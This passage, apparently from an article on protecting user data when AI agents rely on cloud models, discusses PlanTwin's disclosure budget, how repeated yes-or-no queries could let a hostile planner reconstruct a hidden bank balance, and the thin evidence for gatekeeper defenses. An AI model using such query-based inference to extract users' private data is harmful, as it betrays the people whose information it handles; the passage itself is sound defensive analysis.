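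PlanTwin's disclosure budget matters here too, because a provider that can ask unlimited questions about a hidden value can work it out from the answers. Each yes-or-no answer about Alice's balance can halve the range of possible amounts, so 20 answers are enough to determine any balance under $10,000 to the cent.

There is much less evidence for these checks than for the defenses against misleading tool outputs. Yuan and colleagues assume that the provider follows the rules, and Seeam and colleagues exclude both malicious instructions and what the agent later sends to outside services. *PlanTwin* describes its gatekeeper in detail but reports no test with a hostile planner.

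In Alice's case, a simple rule could let the ride company receive the neighbor's address and the pickup times, but nothing from the clinic's letter. Her laptop can enforce that rule whatever the cloud model requests. It would need her approval for any recipient the rule doesn't cover, and she would have to read the request before pressing "allow."
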